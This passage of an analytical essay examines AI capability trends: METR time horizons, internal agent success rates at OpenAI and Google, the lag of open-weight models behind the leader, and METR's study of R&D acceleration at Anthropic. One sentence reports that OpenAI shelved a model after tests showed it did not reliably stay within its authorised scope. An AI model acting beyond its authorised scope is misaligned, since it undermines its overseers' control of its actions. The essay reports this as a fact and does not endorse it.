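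That assumption matters most when a benchmark has no tasks near the horizon. For example, a model that solves 70% of ten-minute tasks gets a horizon of 27 minutes if $\beta$ is 0.6 and 71 minutes if $\beta$ is 0.3. METR calls the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy.

On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. On tests where the agent has to operate websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or almost two years of growth at one doubling every four months. Some of the gap may have come from poor tools rather than poor judgement. In one of these computer-use tests, 75% of the failures its developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

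Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in two years, compared with 64 for a four-month doubling time. Driving is also the only one of these measures that comes from real-world use rather than a benchmark. METR suspects that progress is faster on benchmarks because tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on.

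A time horizon only makes sense where longer tasks are also harder, so in some areas it means very little. Models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

For each benchmark, METR drew the trend through that benchmark's own record-setting models. The comparison therefore shows that the best results in several fields grew at similar speeds, though different models may have led in each. It supports using METR's chart as a rough guide to the pace of progress on other intellectual tests, but not to how long a task an agent can handle there. The horizons are now well over a year out of date. On its current page, METR keeps the general conclusion and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable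 tasks.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Whether a task is a test or ordinary work may matter more than its subject. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as an environment that keeps changing. Witkin thinks the headline result should have been that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before. The messier tasks may also be longer, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of messiness.

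Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses newer data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to agents. He calculates that the agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated by converting ECI scores to METR's scale were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

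Much of that gap arises because the two kinds of number measure different things. The factor of 33 implies an extrapolated horizon of about nine hours at 80% success. METR measured four hours for Mythos Preview, which would be 15 times OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI's agents were newer by October. METR also bases its task lengths on how long newcomers take, and Naam accepts that an expert could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect experts' times, the factor of 33 could shrink to just over three.

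METR would probably agree that some gap exists, since it reports on its own page that agents did worse on messier tasks. According to Naam, the *AI 2027* forecasters also knew there could be a large gap. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success has hardly risen.

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. In October its agents completed 46% of tasks worth two to four human hours and 35% of those worth four to eight. If we treat these as tasks of 170 and 340 minutes, they are one doubling apart, and the slope of METR's curve is

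$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} = 0.46$$

The 50% and 80% horizons are then

$$170 \times 2^{-0.16/0.46} \approx 133 \text{ minutes}, \qquad 170 \times 2^{-(1.39+0.16)/0.46} \approx 16 \text{ minutes}$$

The same calculation for March gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
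| Horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart. At 80% success, it would take about 19 months to double. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, but they are consistent with Naam's account.

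OpenAI's general index rose much faster. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the company's internal version of the ECI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or about 9.6 points in seven months. By the rule of thumb that Naam cites, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, so it should have grown by a factor of 3.8 in that time. Naam is therefore right that the rule failed on OpenAI's own work, at least at the success rate he chose.

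The 80% threshold is very sensitive to failures that have little to do with ability. If one request in ten is too vague for anyone to complete, an agent needs to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but nobody knows exactly how many such requests there are.

OpenAI didn't give its agents a fixed test either. For its September report, it used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, estimated how long they would have taken a person, and left out those with unclear outcomes. It revised the method in November, so the two reports' figures are not directly comparable. Its researchers may also have changed what they delegate. The figures overstate the agents' progress if the researchers learned to pick suitable tasks, and understate it if they moved on to harder tasks of the same length. Google published data for only one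 period, so its figures can't show growth.

The success rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 72% of the time when answering technical questions, 35% when launching training runs, and 29% when building environments for training and testing models. A company whose staff mostly asked technical questions would report a much longer horizon with the same model.

The other big difference is human help. The November figures count tasks that agents completed on their own, but OpenAI had reported in September that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon may still save most of that time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27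 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. So although Naam's numbers are good evidence against leaving such agents alone for a day, they only weakly support the claim that the agents add little to research.

### What $10,000 of agent work bought

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that takes costs into account and doesn't require a task to end in success or failure. It is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

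METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model.

Six models each had one run, starting from the contest's record of March 2026. They had 32 graphics processors and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including on experiments. METR reran the improved training programs many times, because a lucky measurement can look like progress. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these reruns, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about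 1.5%. GPT-5.5 was second, with an improvement of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

These amounts are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the contest. Some of the gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's, and described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

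The dollar values depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human improvements are cheap, GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead, so the order of these two models is uncertain. Each model had only one run, so the order would be uncertain even if METR knew the human cost exactly. The two are about a point apart on the ECI, so their general scores could not have settled the order either.

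Comparing model generations is more informative. GPT-5 took METR's time-horizon record in August 2025 but made no progress in the speedrun, so the record was not a reliable sign of general research ability. GPT-5.5, released eight months after GPT-5, was able to improve well-optimised training code, so GPT-5's failure was not evidence of a lasting limit on agents. METR's own results may also be out of date. The Decoder's report on the expenditure horizon notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which are newer than the models in the study.

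## How quickly do other developers match the leading model?

A record score describes one developer's best model on one date. To draw conclusions about other developers, we also need to know their lag, which is how long they take to reach the same score. If open-weight models usually lag by eight months, a closed model's record in June implies that anyone will be able to download an equally capable model by about February. We can then check whether this prediction about the field was right.

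### Months behind and points behind

A follower's lag on a given date is the time since the record first reached the follower's best score. On a chart of scores over time, this is a horizontal distance. The vertical distance is the number of points between the follower and the record on the same date. If the record rises at a steady rate, we can convert points into months by dividing by that rate, as we did for Mythos Preview's distance from Anthropic's trend line.

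The record on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under a month of progress. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3 in Epoch AI's September data. It was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, or 4.4 months at that rate. The record had passed 157.3 in early March, also 4.4 months before Kimi K3's release.

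Converting points to months is often less accurate than that. GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, came out a month earlier and scored 152.0. It was 10.5 points behind the record, which is nine months at the usual rate. But the record had passed 152.0 only seven months before, because it had risen unusually fast since then. The usual rate has also changed over time. Seven points take six months now but took about ten months before April 2024, so a lag can shrink in months even if the followers get no closer in points.

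We can also start from a record and look forward to see when others beat it. The table does this for five OpenAI models in Epoch's September data:

| Record | Score | Another developer passed it | An open-weight model passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus, after 12 months | Llama 3.1 405B, after 16 months |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1, after 4 months | DeepSeek-R1, after 4 months |
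| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, after 3 months | Qwen3-235B Thinking, after 7 months |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro, after 7 months | Kimi K2.5, after 9 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, after 3 months | Kimi K2.6, after 8 months |

If the lags in the last three rows are a guide, an open-weight model will pass Fable 5's score between mid-January and late March 2027. But three cases are very few, and GPT-4's record lasted much longer. The same was true on WeirdML, where, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4. The table also leaves out records that nobody has matched yet, which could have the longest lags.

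Tiny differences in score can change a lag by months. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 in less than three months, a gap much smaller than o3's 90% interval, which is about three points wide. If we count that as a match, the lag in the table falls from seven months to three.

### Who holds the lead

Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after GPT-4, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to June 2026. They held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the longest lead since then was o1's 98 days.

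Many of the new leaders replaced a model from the same company, so the number of new leaders overstates how often companies overtook each other. Epoch's September data contain 17 new leaders after GPT-4, but the lead moved to a different company only nine times. OpenAI's models held the lead for about 80% of the time between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5. Epoch also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, so a stricter count would give fewer and longer leads.

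A company's distance from the record can change a lot within days. Between 18 November and 11 December 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI each released their best model so far. Anthropic had been 3.4 points behind the record. Gemini 3 Pro increased the gap to 6.1 points, Claude Opus 4.5 reduced it to 3.1, and GPT-5.2 Pro increased it again to 5.1. Measured in months, Anthropic's lag went from three to five, then to less than three, then to more than four. Because the lag depended so much on the date chosen, there is good reason to use an average over a longer period.

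The order of the models can also change later. In data that Epoch AI published for models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of the standard version of GPT-5.2. In the September 2026 edition, which Epoch had refitted with more results, GPT-5.2 was ahead by a quarter of a point.

### Open-weight models

From January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models were on average three months and about seven points behind the best models of any kind, according to Epoch AI. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and eight points.

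Those two numbers seem inconsistent, since eight points are worth almost seven months at the usual rate. Epoch compares eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The mismatch comes mostly from how Epoch decides that an open-weight model has caught up. For each day, it compares the best open-weight model available with earlier record holders in many resampled versions of the index. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of those versions, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up.

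This rule counts an open-weight model as matching any model that isn't clearly better. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the lag grew from four months to six. The six-month figure is more useful for predicting when an open-weight model will equal a record, because a model with only a 5% chance of being as good is probably worse.

The choice of test matters as much as the matching rule. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considers GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory to combine benchmarks in software, science, mathematics and cybersecurity. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index instead. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026,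 covers only hacking. Together with the ECI, they give very different lags for the same model:

| Measure | Model that GLM-5.2 roughly matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
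| Simulated network attacks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

Estimates of how far Z.ai trails the leading model range from three to seven months. Some of that spread is measurement error. The three-month estimate, from the Artificial Analysis index, is also easy to misread because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 when Fable 5 had already reached 60.

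The lag between countries is separate from the lag of open-weight models, since not every Chinese model is open-weight. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Open-weight models may also need far more computing power than most people own. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards were matching the frontier within a year as of August 2025.

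### Do followers lag further on long tasks?

UK AISI's hacking tests suggest that other developers are further behind the leading models on long tasks than on short ones. The short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a website, and every model got five attempts at each of 70 tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier. The long test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which each model attempted ten times. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

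UK AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because the test includes few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. Overall, it estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a shorter gap than the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from this estimate, so we can't assume the same gap on, say, long software projects.

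CAISI's results cover more subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, where an agent has to rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The gap between the models is larger on PortBench, but percentages exaggerate how much larger, because both models are close to the maximum on GPQA. Comparing the odds of success corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds were about twice GLM-5.2's on GPQA and five times as high on PortBench.

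GPT-5.5's odds were only 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified, which also tests coding agents, so the gap isn't always larger on agentic work. SWE-bench Verified and GPQA are public, while CAISI keeps PortBench private, so Z.ai may have prepared for the public tests. But the ratio was 2.5 on ExploitBench, a public test in which agents exploit flaws in a web browser's code. The length of the tasks and the secrecy of the test probably both matter, but four results aren't enough to separate their effects.

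Time horizons would be a good way to compare followers with leaders on long tasks. But METR's charted results for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models all date from 2025, so they can't show how far the best open-weight agents of 2026 are behind the leaders.

More recent estimates are near the upper end of UK AISI's range. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months on its index of cybersecurity benchmarks, where Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. A month earlier, it found a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, so long lags also occur outside agentic tasks. Other developers are probably somewhat further behind on long agentic tasks than on exam-style questions, but most of the evidence for this comes from cybersecurity and a handful of models.

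The lag may matter less to someone with a limited budget. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost UK AISI $6.12 per task at advertised prices, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A model can also be dangerous while it is still behind the leader. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

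### When equal scores mislead

A developer can match the leading model's score partly through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a cheap way to copy skills that the outputs demonstrate well, but the resulting model may remain much weaker on problems the outputs don't cover. Common tests would then understate how far it lags behind the leader.

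Kimi K3 may be an example. It scored slightly higher on the ECI than Google's best model at the time, but when UK AISI and CAISI tested it together, they found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting security flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* names distillation as a possible explanation, but a developer that trained less on security would get the same uneven results.

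Distillation also makes a matching score weaker evidence about the field, because a follower's result is less independent if it trained on the leader's outputs. GPT-5.5 was a useful check on Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 because OpenAI had no time to copy it. If the leader stopped selling access to its best model, the lag could grow suddenly, because a follower that relies on distillation would have less to learn from.

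Preparing for public tests has a similar effect. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch's stricter estimate from six months to nearly a year.

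That correction may be too large, because private testers often use outside companies to run open-weight models, and some of those companies may run them badly. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain that result.

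The ECI is only partly protected from these problems. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose to report the scores that make their models look good, and it tries to limit the bias with its own tests and independent leaderboards.

### The median developer

We can track every developer's best model instead of waiting for one model to match another. The table does this for the nine developers that had released a model with an ECI score in the year before both dates. The last column converts points to months at 14 points a year.

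| Developer | Best score, 1 September 2025 | Best score, 1 September 2026 | Gain | Points behind, 2026 | Months behind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18.0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 11.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 157.3 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
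| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 155.2 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22.1 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Mistral | 135.3 | 142.5 | 7.2 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| **Median score** | 144.4 | 156.4 | 12.0 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

The record rose by 12.5 points over the year and the median by 12.0, so the record was a good guide to how fast the median developer improved. It was a poor guide to individual companies, whose gains ranged from 7 to 22 points. The mean gain was higher, at 13.5 points, largely because Meta recovered from a very weak start.

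The choice of developers has little effect on the median. Adding the 2026 models from Z.ai, Thinking Machines, MiniMax and NVIDIA lowers it from 156.4 to 155.2. A comparison over time still needs a fixed list of developers, because a few weak newcomers could make progress appear to slow. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra, and the record has since risen to about 172 on the same scale, so the median developer may now be much further behind.

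The gains in the table are noisy, because each depends on two uncertain scores and on when a company happened to release its models. One solution is partial pooling, which moves each developer's estimate part of the way towards the average:

$$\tilde{b}_j = w\,b_j + (1-w)\,\bar{b}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $b_j$ is developer $j$'s measured gain and $\bar{b}$ is the average gain. The variance of the true gains between developers is $\tau^2$, and the variance of the noise is $s^2$. If the noise is small, $w$ is close to 1 and each developer's estimate is close to its measured gain, whereas if the noise is large, all the estimates are close to the average.

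The variance of the nine gains is about 22. If we assume the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, it accounts for 9 of the 22, which leaves 13 for real differences between developers and makes $w$ about 0.59. Anthropic's estimated gain then falls from 18.0 to 16.2 points, and Mistral's rises from 7.2 to 9.8. A fuller version would fit a line to all of a developer's models, so that a developer with many scored models kept more of its own slope than one with only two. It would also have to allow for developers learning from each other's models, which means their gains aren't independent.

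We can use the same weights to calculate how much one model's surprising score should change our estimates for other developers. If Fable 5 had scored nine points higher, Anthropic's measured gain would have been nine points higher and the average of the nine developers one point higher. The pooled estimate would have risen by 5.7 points for Anthropic and by 0.4 points for each of the others.

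## What do unreleased models change?

Comparisons between developers mostly use models that are on sale or publicly documented, but the developers' own staff often work with newer ones. A developer trains and tests a model, starts using it for its own research, and only then decides whether to sell it. Sometimes it decides not to. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A model like that may never appear on a public chart, although it shows what the company can build.

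Public evaluations can also appear long after a release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the dates of METR's evaluations. METR published its evaluation of GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after OpenAI released the model. It published its evaluation of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late October, more than four months after the release, when Anthropic had already replaced the model with an upgraded version. But METR published its evaluation of o1-preview on the day of the release, so its results for OpenAI's newest model appeared several weeks before its results for an older Anthropic model.

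### Release dates and training dates

Trend lines normally use release dates because developers rarely publish when they finished training a model. If the delay between training and release changes, the trend line can bend even though the pace of progress hasn't changed.

Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, and each model scores five points more than the last. It tests its first three models for seven months before releasing them. Then, under pressure from competitors, it shortens the delay by two months for each new model.

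| Model | Score | Training finished | Delay | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | month 0 | 7 months | month 7 |
| B | 135 | month 4 | 7 months | month 11 |
| C | 140 | month 8 | 7 months | month 15 |
| D | 145 | month 12 | 5 months | month 17 |
| E | 150 | month 16 | 3 months | month 19 |
| F | 155 | month 20 | 1 month | month 21 |

By training date, the company improves by 15 points a year throughout. By release date, it improves by 15 points a year up to model C and by 30 points a year afterwards, so progress seems to have doubled in speed. In general,

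$$\text{apparent rate} = \frac{g}{1 + L'}$$

where $g$ is the true rate and $L'$ is the number of months by which the delay grows for each month that passes. Here the delay shrinks by two months every four months, so $L'$ is −0.5 and the apparent rate is twice the true one.

A shrinking delay can't make progress look faster for long, because the delay can't fall below zero. Cutting it from seven months to one brings forward six months of progress, or 7.5 points, and after that the line returns to its old slope. Conversely, if longer safety testing adds a month to the delay every two months, a company that has become 1.5 times as fast will seem not to have sped up.

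Unreleased models also have no release date. If a chart dates them by the end of training but dates public models by release, it places the newest models too early relative to the others. If release always came two months after training ended, a year of a company's progress would seem to have taken ten months, and its pace would look 1.2 times as fast as it was.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

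METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study so far of a company's unreleased models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

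The main result uses the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a forum user's adapted copy of METR's graph (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), the newer trend line rises by about 29 points a year. That implies the older line rose by about 15, so Anthropic gained around 14 points more in a year than it would have at its old pace. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR equates the year's progress with that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

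METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

The data include three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because of these models. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at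 1.5 or more.

The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 across three estimates made within weeks is weak evidence of an acceleration. The estimates share most of their data, and the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is only about three points over a year. The 90% interval for a single leading model's score on Epoch's index can be wider than three points.

### One step or a steeper line?

The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and that its pace was otherwise unchanged. He was always sceptical of this reading, and he thinks the unreleased models rule it out.

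On Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's models improved faster after Claude Opus 4.5, but how much faster depends on the end date. Anthropic's best score rose by 7.0 points from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, or 13.7 points a year. It then rose by 12.5 points in the six and a half months to Claude Fable 5, or 23 points a year, which is 1.7 times the earlier pace. But no Anthropic model beat Fable 5 before September. If we count the time until 1 September, the pace was only 16 points a year, or 1.2 times the earlier one. A single jump would produce the same fast rise and flat summer, and only later models could show whether the rise would resume.

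In April, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its old trend line. If the pace had stayed at 15 points a year apart from this step, Anthropic would have gained about 21 points in the year from October 2025. That is 1.4 times the usual amount, just below METR's interval. A line fitted to models spread evenly over the year, starting from the old trend, also comes out about 1.4 times as steep as before. With no change of pace, the step would have to be about 14 points to produce the 29 points in METR's graph, more than twice the size of the one Anthropic measured.

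A jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with different lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the faster pace starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69.

When dprkay left out all the Mythos models, the remaining ones improved by almost 35 points a year. Progress among the smaller models therefore sped up too, which suggests that a larger model doesn't explain the whole acceleration. But the smaller models may have improved by training on the larger model's output, and dprkay had to guess which family each unreleased model belonged to. The error bars are also very large, as dprkay points out, so these refits are better for showing which explanations remain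 possible than for choosing between them.

### How many models carry the result?

The three unreleased models add less information than three unrelated models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's graph as two public models, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of a single underlying model. The unreleased versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public ones, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace. In those two cases, at least, the models available to the public were not far behind those available to Anthropic's staff.

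An invented example shows how much a few scores could matter. Suppose ten models are spread evenly over the year since October 2025, and the new line has to start from the old trend. If model $i$ came out $t_i$ years after the start and its score is too high by $e_i$ points, the slope is too high by

$$\Delta b = \frac{\sum t_i e_i}{\sum t_i^2}$$

With $t_i$ running from 0.1 to 1.0, the denominator is 3.85. If only the newest model's score is three points too high, the slope is 0.8 points a year too high, and a ratio of 1.9 should have been 1.85. If the last three scores are all three points too high, the ratio should have been 1.76.

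No single model is likely to account for the result, but an error shared by several new models could account for a good part of it. Such an error could come from the way the unreleased models are dated or from the benchmarks. METR describes the benchmarks as increasingly saturated, so a few hard tests may determine all the newest scores. The acceleration doesn't depend on the unreleased models, since Anthropic had already found a ratio of 1.7 without the newest ones. The unreleased models mainly make it much harder to believe that progress returned to its old pace after April.

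### Was the old pace unusually slow?

A slope ratio can be high because the recent pace is fast or because the earlier pace was slow. METR says its estimate may be too high partly because Anthropic's growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

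The blogger nostalgebraist gives a more specific explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal data. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to coding agents, because they were not yet good enough.

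OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since September 2024 for the best reasoning models, most of which were OpenAI's. If the two scales are similar, OpenAI's pace has increased by less than 20%.

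This favours nostalgebraist's explanation for much of Anthropic's speed-up, though an average since August 2025 could hide a faster pace in the last few months. The overall record also points to something in between, rising from about 150 points in October 2025 to about 172 roughly a year later. That is around 20 points a year, close to METR's 1.4, but the estimate uses only two scores, and the second may be an outlier.

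### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that share applies to the 14 extra points a year, about 11 come from AI and 3 from other causes. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be only 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% doesn't apply to the whole year.

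Part of the case is that METR is confident training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious other cause. Mythos Preview could still have done well because of its size, since a company can train one unusually large model while its compute keeps growing at the same rate.

The direct evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's staff. They told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that it could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

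Output is harder to exaggerate than how productive people feel. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line is worth as much as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption is questionable because agents can easily write longer code than a person would for the same result. Even if Kwa is right, the pace of progress may not have doubled.

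Some of Anthropic's researchers emphasise other causes. Of the 11 whom METR quotes, two name hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another favours an explanation that doesn't involve AI, but the public version redacts it. The 80% is an informed guess by people who saw evidence that readers can't see, and it deserves much less weight than the 1.9.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about several potential bottlenecks during the work and isn't confident in this conclusion. Because the details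 were redacted, readers cannot judge whether METR overlooked one.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full reply. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says AI is speeding up the company's research, though it's hard to say by how much. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thinks publishing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

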